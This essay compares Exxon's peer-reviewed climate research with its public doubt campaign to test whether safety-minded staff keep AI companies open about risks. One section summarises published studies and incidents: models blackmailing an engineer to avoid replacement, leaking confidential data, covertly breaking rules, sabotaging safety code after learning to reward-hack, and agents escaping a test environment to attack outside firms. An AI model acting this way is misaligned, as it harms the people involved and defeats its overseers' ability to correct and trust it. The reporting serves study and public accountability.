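# Exxon's published climate science and what it shows about AI companies that publish their own safety findings

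## What Exxon's scientists published and what the company told the public

Exxon, one of the world's largest oil companies, began its own research on carbon dioxide and the climate in the late 1970s, and its scientists published the results in peer-reviewed papers from 1983. From 1989 Exxon's leaders told the public that climate science was too uncertain to justify cuts in fossil fuel use, and ExxonMobil's leaders also said this after Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999. In 2015 the American non-profit newsroom Inside Climate News compared the company's research with its public statements in a series that began with *Exxon's Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels' Role in Global Warming Decades Ago*. Dozens of cities, counties and states have since sued ExxonMobil and other fossil fuel companies, accusing them of deceit or seeking payment for climate damage.

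The case also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a good deal of research on the dangers of their own products. Some people hope that employees who care about safety will get a company's risk findings made public and that this will check the company, an idea called staff-driven transparency. Critics of the idea point to Exxon, which disputed the science even though the findings were public.

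### The tanker and the models

In July 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the company's Management Committee that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. A year later he passed on outside estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by 2 to 3 °C on average, and by as much as 10 °C at the poles. He thought the world had perhaps five to ten years before hard decisions about energy became critical. In a 1978 document that Inside Climate News found in the company's files, Henry Shaw, who led the research that followed, wrote that Exxon needed a credible team able to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation".

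Shaw's group was open about having commercial as well as scientific reasons for its work. In March 1979 Shaw, his assistant Edward Garvey and two Columbia University geochemists, Wallace Broecker and Taro Takahashi, presented their plans to an official at the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency. Their slides are attached to Garvey (2019), *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee*. Among the reasons they gave for Exxon's involvement were assessing how the greenhouse effect might affect the company's business, giving the government good information to lower the risk of bad policy, and improving Exxon's image. The government declined to take part, and Exxon alone paid for the work.

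Exxon's main climate research project used a supertanker, the Esso Atlantic, which sailed between the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. From August 1979, instruments on board measured carbon dioxide in the air and surface water along the route. The scientists wanted to know how quickly the oceans absorb the carbon dioxide people emit, because that rate largely determined how long Exxon had before the build-up in the atmosphere might force a move away from fossil fuels. Inside Climate News found a project budget of more than $1 million over three years, but Garvey remembered spending of over $900,000 a year at the peak.

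Exxon ended the project abruptly in 1982, when the oil market collapsed and the company was laying off staff, before Garvey's team had finished processing the data. *Exxon global CO2 measurement system* (Garvey, Prahl and colleagues, 1982) was the only journal article Exxon's own staff published from the voyages, and it dealt with the equipment. The Columbia scientists had insisted on the right to publish freely, which mattered because the measurements later reached the scientific literature through their papers.

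By then Exxon had moved to computer models, which were much cheaper than an instrumented ship. Brian Flannery, a Harvard astronomer skilled at mathematical modelling, joined in 1980. Andrew Callegari, a mathematician from New York University, arrived at about the same time and took over the carbon dioxide research from Shaw in 1981, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models*. Callegari then recruited an old colleague, the physicist Martin Hoffert, as an outside consultant. In *Written Testimony* to a House subcommittee, Hoffert (2019) recalled that he made peer-reviewed publication a condition of joining and that Exxon welcomed it. He and the group published eight peer-reviewed papers together, three while he was a paid consultant, which he remained until 1987, and five afterwards, the last in 2002.

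Exxon's scientists used energy balance models, which calculate the earth's temperature from the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the heat it sends back to space, without simulating the weather in detail. They added a simple representation of the ocean, which stores heat and so delays the warming.

Exxon's researchers used the models early on to test an academic argument that would have suited an oil company. In 1979 Reginald Newell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Thomas Dopplick of the US Air Force had argued that extra evaporation would cool the tropics, and that doubled carbon dioxide would therefore warm the earth by less than about 1 °C. Hoffert, Flannery, Callegari and two co-authors examined the argument in the *Journal of the Atmospheric Sciences* in 1983, and three of them returned to it in an American Geophysical Union volume in 1984.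 They found that the world as a whole would still warm by more than Newell and Dopplick expected, even if evaporation did cool the equator.

The dispute was over climate sensitivity, which is how much the earth's average surface temperature eventually rises when the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Exxon estimated 1.3 to 3.1 °C, while leading research institutions estimated 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Exxon's range comes from an internal document, not from the journal papers. Shaw presented it at a company conference in March 1984 beside projections from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the National Academy of Sciences and MIT, according to Inside Climate News' *More Exxon Documents Show How Much It Knew About Climate*. He expected carbon dioxide to double only by 2090, later than the other three did. Exxon's estimates were thus on the mild side but clearly within mainstream science. In an internal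 letter of 1982, Roger Cohen, who headed theoretical sciences at Exxon's research laboratories, had put the scientific consensus at 3 °C, give or take 1.5, and recommended publishing the group's results.

The most prominent publication came in 1985, when the US Department of Energy issued a multi-volume survey of climate science. Fifteen scientists wrote the volume *Projecting the Climatic Effects of Increasing Carbon Dioxide*, and Flannery was the only one from industry. In their chapter, he and Hoffert projected that the earth would warm by 1 °C between the Industrial Revolution and 2000, and by another 2 to 5 °C over the following hundred years. The first figure was somewhat high. According to Inside Climate News, the world had warmed by about 0.8 °C by 2015.

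The models have nevertheless held up well. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, published in *Science* in 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared every projection they could find in the company's documents from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. There were 16, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists built or ran, usually with academic partners, and the scientists took the other four from outside work. Ten of the 16, or 63 per cent, matched the observed rate of warming within the margin of error. Counting each graph or table once, instead of counting high and low scenarios separately, gives ten out of 12 graphs and tables, or 83 per cent, which is why the finding is often quoted as a range. The central projection in the 1985 chapter scored 99 per cent on a scale where 100 is a perfect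 match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits over the industry's conduct. I would not make much of that for this finding, since anyone can repeat the comparison between the printed numbers and thermometer records.

In November 1982 Exxon's environmental affairs manager sent 15 executives and managers a briefing, *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect* (Glaser, 1982), and told them not to distribute it outside the company. *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect* stated that holding back the warming "would require major reductions in fossil fuel combustion", but considered a rapid change of energy source premature, given the scientific uncertainty and the cost to the world's economies. A month earlier Edward David, the president of Exxon's research company, had said publicly at a climate conference that few people doubted the world was moving away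 from dependence on fossil fuels. Exxon's annual reports to shareholders in these years did not go into the problem.

### The turn to public doubt

In June 1988 NASA climate scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming had begun, and the subject became front-page news. Within months, Exxon's managers had decided to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. A 1989 strategy memo added advice to talk more about costs and political realities. *Written Testimony* (Supran, 2024), given to the Senate Budget Committee, includes both passages.

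On 22 February 1989, an Exxon manager presented the company's new position to the board of directors. *Potential Enhanced Greenhouse Effects* (Levine, 1989) described the greenhouse effect as real and natural, but Levine told the directors he did not believe science had yet demonstrated that humans were enhancing it. That position was defensible on its own. Exxon's researchers had expected extra carbon dioxide to warm the earth, but they had not expected anyone to be able to distinguish the warming from natural variation until about 2000, give or take five years, so a person could accept everything in their papers and still say in 1989 that nobody had detected the effect. The argument became harder to defend in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported "a discernible human influence" on the climate. Haroon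 Kheshgi, Exxon's leading climate scientist, was a contributing author.

Exxon did much of its public arguing through other groups. It helped found and lead the Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of large companies opposed to government limits on fossil fuel emissions. Members also included BP, Chevron, Shell and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main US trade association. In 1996 the coalition circulated a briefing that accused Ben Santer, a government laboratory scientist, of manipulating the IPCC's review process, an accusation that Supran calls false. The coalition also spent $13 million campaigning against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 international agreement to cut emissions. The State Department later told the coalition that President George W. Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the coalition's input.

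Exxon's chairman and chief executive, Lee Raymond, told the Economic Club of Detroit in 1996 that the evidence of a significant human effect on the climate was "inconclusive". In October 1997, shortly before governments met for climate talks in Kyoto, he told the World Petroleum Congress in Beijing that climate models were "notoriously inaccurate" and that waiting 20 years to act was highly unlikely to make a significant difference to temperatures in the middle of the 21st century. He also argued that only 4 per cent of the carbon dioxide entering the atmosphere came from human activity and the rest came from nature, so cutting such a small share defied common sense.

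Raymond's percentage was roughly right, but his conclusion did not follow from it. Nature absorbs about as much carbon dioxide as it releases, so the small human addition accounts for nearly all of the increase. Exxon's own staff showed this on a slide in a 1979 presentation, which Garvey later gave to Congress. On that chart, the oceans release 90 billion tonnes a year and absorb the same amount. Plants absorb 56 billion tonnes, and respiration and decay return 31 billion and 25 billion. Fuel burning adds 5 billion tonnes with no matching absorption. That is about 3 per cent of all the carbon dioxide entering the air, close to Raymond's figure.

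A leaked 1998 plan set out the aim of the wider effort. By Supran's account, Exxon, Chevron, the American Petroleum Institute, utilities and several advocacy groups drew it up, and they defined victory as the point when average citizens and the media "recognize uncertainties in climate science". Exxon's published research was no obstacle to changing public opinion, since few of the people the plan was meant to reach read geophysics journals.

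Before Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, it was Mobil that ran newspaper advertorials casting doubt on climate science (paid advertisements written and laid out like opinion articles). Exxon relied on Raymond's speeches and on the groups it backed. Some accounts do not separate the two companies, including Hoffert's testimony, which mentions newspaper advertisements by Exxon from around the time his consultancy ended. The published modelling was Exxon's, so a 1997 Mobil advertorial is not an example of a company contradicting its own scientists' papers. Mobil did know about the subject, though, because its scientists sat with Exxon's on an industry task force that monitored climate research between 1979 and 1983.

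After the merger, the same company employed the scientists and ran the advertorials. In "Unsettled Science," a 2000 advertorial in the *New York Times*, ExxonMobil claimed that scientists could not possibly attribute the recent warming to human causes. Raymond, by then head of ExxonMobil, suggested sunspots and the wobble of the earth as causes in a 2005 television interview. Meanwhile, Kheshgi kept publishing. A 2003 paper he wrote with the atmospheric scientist Atul Jain contains two of the projections that Supran and colleagues tested, and both agreed with the temperatures later observed.

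Michael MacCracken, who had worked alongside Exxon's researchers and co-edited the 1985 Department of Energy volume, wrote to the ExxonMobil board in September 2002, as he was leaving his post as the federal government's chief scientist for global warming research. *Exxon Sowed Doubt About Climate Science for Decades* (Hasemyer and Cushman 2015) quotes him telling the directors that they were "on the wrong side of history". Some of the original researchers, however, expressed doubt about human-caused warming. Flannery, who became the company's chief scientist, wrote in 1999 that the jury was still out on any quantifiable human effect, and Cohen in 2008 called the case for man-made warming "flimsy".

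Between 1992 and 2017, Exxon and later ExxonMobil gave $39 million to 73 organisations that Supran classes as climate-denying. In 2006 the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, took the unusual step of writing to ExxonMobil to complain. Bob Ward, its senior manager for policy communication, called the company's statements on uncertainty "inaccurate and misleading" and demanded that it stop funding dozens of groups that he said were distorting the science. ExxonMobil announced in 2008 that it would end support for several of them. By Supran's count, it still gave $1.5 million to 11 climate-denying organisations in 2017, close to its yearly average since 1992.

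### Two claims inside one hope

Frontier developers publish their findings about risk mainly in safety papers and system cards. A safety paper is a research article by a developer's staff on dangerous or unwanted behaviour in AI models. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's abilities, risks and behaviour in tests. Of the two, safety papers are closer to what Flannery and Hoffert wrote. Exxon had no exact equivalent of a system card, but the closest is probably the 1982 briefing, which described the harm the company's main product might do and which Exxon shared only with its own managers.

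The case for staff-driven transparency rests on two claims, and one can be true without the other. The publication claim is that staff can get a company's findings published. The restraint claim is that publication then limits what the company says and does. Exxon's history mostly supports the publication claim. Hoffert and the Columbia geochemists both asked for the freedom to publish and got it, and the modelling appeared in journals even though it pointed to trouble for the oil business. The unfinished tanker data are a partial exception.

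Critics offer Exxon as a counterexample to the restraint claim. Hoffert had believed something very similar. He testified that he worked with Exxon partly because he thought papers with its scientists' names on them, acknowledging that climate change was real, could make the subject less polarised, and partly because he hoped the results would persuade the company to invest in other sources of energy. In his judgement, Exxon instead spent the following years "publicly promoting views that its own scientists knew were wrong".

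## The view that safety-minded staff will keep AI companies open

Hoffert would work for Exxon only if he could publish, and Exxon agreed. People who think staff will keep AI companies open expect many more employees to make the same demand, and expect the companies to lose far more than Exxon would have by refusing. Exxon could keep selling oil without its climate modellers, but a frontier AI developer that lost its researchers could not build its next model.

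### The argument and who makes it

Different people have argued for different parts of the case. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Very few people can build the most capable AI models, and a company that loses them cannot quickly replace them.
2. Many of these people worry about the dangers of AI, often more than their managers do.
3. They can easily move to a rival, or found one.
4. They know people at other companies and learn how those companies behave.
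5. They want to publish their work.
6. A company that buries findings about risk will therefore lose people it needs, and the findings will come out anyway.
7. Companies know this, so they publish.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, once advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because "there aren't enough researchers to go around". *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens with that remark and argues that AI researchers had won some of their fights with employers because they shared a coherent culture and had bargaining power, meaning they could harm a company that refused to agree with them. In April 2018, for example, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract.

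The fullest recent version of this view is *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It relays one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and describes pay packages of $5 million a year or more. It argues that employees have less reason than executives to put the share price first, and that they can work across companies on a common approach. It calls them "society's first line of defense and its last". It also concedes that a single employee may not be able to stop a release, that executives control the budgets, and that others replace the people who resign.

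*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues against working at frontier developers, addresses the idea that the findings would come out anyway. It disputes the claim, among others, that the public will need people on the inside who can sound the alarm as research becomes more secretive.

In February 2026, employees of competing AI companies acted together. The Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to accept military uses of AI that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter backing Anthropic's limits. The letter accused the Pentagon of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", a tactic that depended on employees not knowing where their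 counterparts stood. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that the number of signatures later approached a thousand.

Other episodes are less encouraging. Belfield records that after the Maven letter, Google employees had to organise again over a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and that two of them complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) finds some evidence that big AI companies have since taken on more military work with less resistance from staff.

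Employees used their power most dramatically in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, which he soon did. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, later said he had given the board misleading information and no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch. Scarce employees can get what they want from a company, but in this case they wanted to overrule the board that oversaw it, and their demand had nothing to do with openness.

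### What secrecy costs an employer

Economists have tried to estimate how much money the freedom to publish is worth to scientists. If scientists value it, an employer that forbids publishing should have to pay more to hire the same person. Extra pay that makes up for something a job lacks is called a compensating differential.

The best-known estimate is by the economist Scott Stern. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, used a survey of biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several job offers. For each offer he had the salary and how far the employer would let the biologist take part in open science, including by publishing. Simply comparing salaries across people would mislead, because the strongest candidates tend to attract both more money and more freedom. Stern instead compared the offers that the same person received. In simplified form:

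salary offered = a + bS

Here S measures how much open science the job allows, b is the effect of that freedom on pay, and a covers everything about the candidate that all employers value. Subtracting one of a candidate's offers from another removes a and isolates b.

Stern found that employers that allowed more science offered the same person less money, and this held when he left out university jobs. The finding depended on comparing the offers each person received. A 1999 working-paper version put the discount at about 25 per cent. At that rate, an employer that banned publishing would have to pay about a third more for the same biologist.

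That supports the premise that scientists want to publish, but it also shows that employers can pay them to accept secrecy. Some employers in Stern's data restricted publishing and made up for it with higher salaries.

Later work used surveys instead of real job offers and found that scientists differ a great deal in how much they value publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) drew on data from more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Some would hardly give up publishing for any amount of money. But among those most likely to look for jobs in industrial research, over a third would give it up without extra pay. Candidates who wanted to contribute to society required more money to give it up, while those who cared more about money required less.

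In *The Price of Silence*, a related survey, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept industrial jobs with different publishing rules. They concluded that a company could keep its results secret cheaply by hiring people who care little about publishing. But abler scientists tended to care more about it, so a company will struggle to hire the best people without letting them publish. This helps the case for staff-driven transparency, since frontier developers compete for those people.

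None of these studies was about AI, but Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades by linking their papers to government employment records. Researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry published 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtained far more patents. Their earnings rose by 63 per cent relative to similar people who changed jobs within universities. By 2021 the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million a year, against $392,000 for the top 1 per cent in universities.

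The 63 per cent is well above the extra third that Stern's figure implies, although the comparison is crude. The higher salary may pay for many things besides silence, and the study does not show whether people stopped publishing because employers forbade it or because they had other work. It also covers AI researchers in general, not the much smaller group who study risk. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that most AI researchers would insist on publishing whatever the pay.

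A general wish to publish is also not enough to support the argument. Stern studied biologists who were choosing between jobs that allowed open science and jobs that restricted it. An AI company can let its staff publish dozens of papers but hold one back, and the researchers who wrote that paper may not think it worth resigning over.

People also leave for mixed reasons, so managers may not learn much from a resignation. In *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a former OpenAI employee wished the company would improve its security but said that was not why they had left.

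### Alarming findings that developers have published

The best evidence for the view is what frontier developers have published about their own models. Five examples from 2025 and 2026 stand out.

In May 2025 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4. In one test the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. Anthropic also disclosed in the card that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had advised against releasing an early version of the model. Anthropic published the card in its own name, without a list of authors.

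A month later, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models from several developers. Most of its eight authors worked for Anthropic. The researchers placed each model in a simulated workplace where it faced replacement or had a goal that conflicted with the company's. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information. In the main blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

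In September 2025, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of whether training could stop a model from secretly breaking rules or withholding information from the people it worked for. OpenAI's o3 model did such things in 13 per cent of test runs before the training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. They also reported that the trained models recognised more often that they were in a test, which accounted for part of the improvement.

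In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The paper has about 20 authors, most of them Anthropic staff. They took a research model that had information about how to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training process. Once it had learned to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

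The fifth example was a real incident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

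### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories argued that no single company or country could slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a pause.

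By 2 August 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, who had co-founded OpenAI. On the evening the letter came out, the researcher Andrew Trask counted the signatures from three companies and compared them with the number of employees each had on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced his figures:

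| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares probably understate how many researchers are worried, because the employee totals include sales, legal and office staff, and some people who agree with a letter will not sign it publicly. The letter is good evidence that concern about risk is common among the people who build these models, including senior ones, and that they can organise across companies. It is much weaker evidence about openness, because the signatories wanted something from the government and did not ask their employers to release any findings.

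The letter also came after OpenAI had disclosed the attack, so in this case publication may have prompted the staff to speak out, rather than staff pressure leading to publication.

### How much staff pressure explains

Disclosure laws cannot explain the four publications from 2025, because no law required companies to publish them. California's disclosure law for frontier developers took effect only in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index* that the industry had "no common regulatory floor".

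The Hugging Face disclosure is weak evidence of staff pressure for a different reason. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, five days before OpenAI said its own agents were involved. OpenAI could perhaps have kept quiet for a while, but Hugging Face was already investigating.

Companies also had commercial reasons to publish the 2025 findings. The blackmail study showed Google's model behaving as badly as Anthropic's, so publishing it did not put Anthropic at an obvious disadvantage. OpenAI's paper with Apollo and Anthropic's paper on cheating each described ways to reduce the problem it reported, which let the companies show progress as well as danger. Business customers who give agents access to their email and files have an interest in such findings. A frightening result also brings publicity, since it suggests that a model is powerful and its maker is candid.

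Rivalry may also explain why AI companies are open about safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a "race to the top" in which companies compete to build safer systems. According to Fortune (2025), he says Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a set of safety commitments tied to a model's abilities, to encourage others to follow. Other companies adopted similar policies, but Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that this does not prove Anthropic caused the change, because all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators.

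Supporters of staff-driven transparency can fairly reply that Anthropic's founders were themselves employees who left OpenAI. Some people who have founded companies this way say they did it to pursue different values on safety. If Anthropic publishes its safety findings because of who founded it, then employees who left OpenAI are part of the reason. But their influence came from running a new company rather than from threatening to leave OpenAI.

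Departures can also leave companies with fewer people to press them, if the most worried researchers gather at one developer. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to rebuild the safety team capacity it had lost. OpenAI still published its work with Apollo two months later, so its openness did not depend on keeping all the safety staff who had left.

The differences between companies are harder to explain with this argument. The institute assessed seven developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale harm. Meta and xAI did not, though they competed for many of the same scarce researchers. On sharing information, the institute gave Anthropic an A−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B, xAI a C+ and Meta a D. Scarcity gives researchers power at all these companies, but whether they use it to demand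 openness seems to depend on who works there and what the leadership wants. Anthropic had the best grade and the largest share of signatures on the July letter. Either its staff or its leadership could account for this, because a company that values openness will attract people who want it.

The clearest evidence for this view would be a company disclosing something it wanted to keep secret because its employees pushed for it. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy comes close. As of July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies that had published its policy in full, and it did so after reporters revealed that it had restricted what departing employees could say about the company. The pressure worked only with press coverage, and OpenAI released an employment policy, which is very different from releasing an unwelcome finding about one of its models.

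## The view that Exxon's publishing left the public misled

Critics of staff-driven transparency argue that Exxon's papers failed to restrain the company because hardly anyone outside the field read them, while millions could see Mobil's and later ExxonMobil's newspaper advertisements. By this argument, an AI company could let its staff publish every safety paper they write and still leave the public misled about the risks.

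Most of the evidence about Exxon comes from Supran and Oreskes, two researchers in Harvard University's history of science department. After journalists began reporting on Exxon's old research in 2015, ExxonMobil posted some of its internal documents and told people to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind". Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, which examined whether Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil had told the general public something different from what the companies' scientists and managers were telling each other. They agreed that Exxon had not hidden its climate research.

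### Sorting and coding the documents

They assembled 187 documents and grouped them by how easily outsiders could get them. The least accessible were 32 internal memos and reports, all but two from before the IPCC's first assessment in 1990. Another 72 were peer-reviewed publications from 1982 to 2014, mostly journal articles, with some chapters in government reports and books. A further 47 public documents, such as conference papers, speeches and company pamphlets, were not peer-reviewed. The remaining 36 were advertorials touching on climate change that Mobil and ExxonMobil ran in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004. Kheshgi was an author of 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications, which means that one employee and his academic partners produced much of the scientific record that ExxonMobil cites in its defence.

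To classify a document, a researcher read its abstract, introduction and conclusion, and as much of the rest as seemed necessary, looking for passages on whether global warming is real, caused by humans, serious and solvable. Earlier research had found that people's beliefs on these four points help predict whether they support climate policy, and arguments against action usually attack one of them.

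The researchers treated "real" and "human-caused" together. A passage acknowledged human-caused warming if it said that people were the main cause, called this known, or assumed it. A 1995 paper on making seawater more alkaline so the ocean would store more carbon counted as an acknowledgement, because the proposal makes sense only if carbon dioxide warms the planet. A passage expressed doubt if it described the warming, or the human part in it, as uncertain. Documents with only one kind of passage went under "Acknowledge" or "Doubt", and documents with both went under "Acknowledge and Doubt".

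On seriousness, the researchers looked for descriptions of harm or suggestions that it was uncertain or exaggerated. On solvability, they recorded only doubt, meaning claims that cutting emissions was nearly impossible or would cost more than it was worth.

Two people reading the same memo may classify it differently, so both researchers independently coded a random 36 of the documents. They reached the same overall verdict on human-caused warming 89 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and they therefore also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for it:

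α = 1 − (disagreement observed / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the coders agreed perfectly, and 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Alpha was 0.85 for the verdicts on human-caused warming and 0.77 for the verdicts on seriousness. By the usual convention, 0.8 is good and anything below about 0.67 is unusable, so the seriousness results are a little less reliable.

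The researchers also made allowance for doubt that was reasonable at the time. A scientist could fairly question in 1982 whether the earth had begun to warm, but not in 2000. They excused doubt that warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubt that humans were causing it in documents from 1995 or earlier, because the IPCC first reached each conclusion in those years. Many scientists had reached the same conclusions sooner, so the cut-off dates favour the companies.

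### Papers against advertorials

Many of the documents said nothing about the cause of warming. The percentages that Supran and Oreskes report cover only those that took a position:

| Type of document | Total | Took a position on human-caused warming | Acknowledged it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 39 | 83% |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Public, not peer-reviewed | 47 | 35 | 23 | 66% |
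| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81 per cent) expressed doubt and two were mixed. Including the documents that took no position lowers the percentages, with 54 per cent of all the papers acknowledging human-caused warming and 58 per cent of all the advertorials doubting it. The contrast remains, since only one of the 72 papers was categorised as "Doubt".

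The share of internal documents that acknowledge human-caused warming depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. With it, the share is 80 per cent of the 20 documents that take a position. Without it, only 18 documents take a position, of which three (17 per cent) acknowledge human-caused warming outright, eleven are mixed and four express doubt. For example, the 1982 briefing to Exxon's managers stated that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", but it also gave Exxon's estimate of how far doubling carbon dioxide would warm the earth. These statements are compatible, because the first is about what scientists had measured and the second about what they expected. The briefing counts as an acknowledgement with the allowance and as mixed without it.

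Exxon's managers heard plenty of doubts, so it would be wrong to quote the 80 per cent as proof that they heard none. But even without the allowance, 14 of the 18 internal documents acknowledge human-caused warming at least in part, compared with five of the 26 advertorials. Managers learned about both the scientists' expectations and their doubts, while newspaper readers mostly read about the doubts.

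Another difficulty is that nearly all the internal documents come from before 1990, while most of the advertorials that expressed doubt came later, including nine in 1997 alone. The memos therefore show what Exxon knew before the public campaign but are poor evidence of what managers privately believed during it. The papers make a better comparison because they kept appearing throughout the campaign. In 2004, for instance, Kheshgi published work on how long the ocean would keep absorbing carbon dioxide if the world stabilised the amount in the air. The same year, ExxonMobil wrote in an advertorial that the previous summer's heat in Europe "does not confirm a warming world". That was true, since one hot summer cannot confirm a trend. But the company also wrote that scientific uncertainties still limited people's ability to measure the human role in recent climate change objectively, nine years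 after the IPCC had found that role discernible.

The evidence is uneven on the other two questions, whether warming would be serious and whether it can be solved. Of the 21 advertorials that took a position on seriousness, 13 doubted it, but few of the papers dealt with harm, so the comparison is weak. Even if the four types of document did not really differ, a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in nine. The gap on solvability is much wider, with 23 of 36 advertorials expressing doubt compared with two of 72 papers. I would give that less weight than the results on the cause of warming, because whether a climate policy costs too much is partly a political judgement, and a company can accept all of the science and still oppose the Kyoto Protocol.

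The researchers also searched for mentions of stranded assets, which are reserves of oil, gas or coal that companies may never be able to sell if governments limit emissions. They found the idea in 24 of the papers, memos and other documents, sometimes with estimates of how much carbon the world could still burn, but in none of the advertorials.

### Who read what

The companies' papers had a small audience. Supran and Oreskes found that the peer-reviewed publications had a median of 21 citations. The mean was 60 because a few papers were cited far more than the rest. Other public documents had a median of two citations. From these figures they estimated that a typical document had tens to hundreds of readers. Most of the papers were too technical for a general reader, and most of the journals required a subscription. To collect them all, the researchers needed the Harvard and MIT libraries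 and loans from elsewhere.

Mobil, and then ExxonMobil, ran an advertorial on the opinion page of the *New York Times* every Thursday from 1972 to 2001. These made up a quarter of all the advertorials on that page. Each cost about $31,000 in 2016 money, a discounted rate, and had millions of readers. At that price, all 36 advertorials in the study would have cost about $1.1 million. Even if a scientific paper had 1,000 readers and an advertorial only one million, the advertorial would have reached 1,000 times as many people.

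Citations are only a rough measure of readership, and they miss some of the ways the science reached people. The researchers left IPCC reports out of the count, but Kheshgi helped write the 2001 report's summary for policymakers, which attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activities. Officials around the world read that summary, but they would have taken it as the IPCC's conclusion, and it did not correct what ExxonMobil was telling newspaper readers in its own name.

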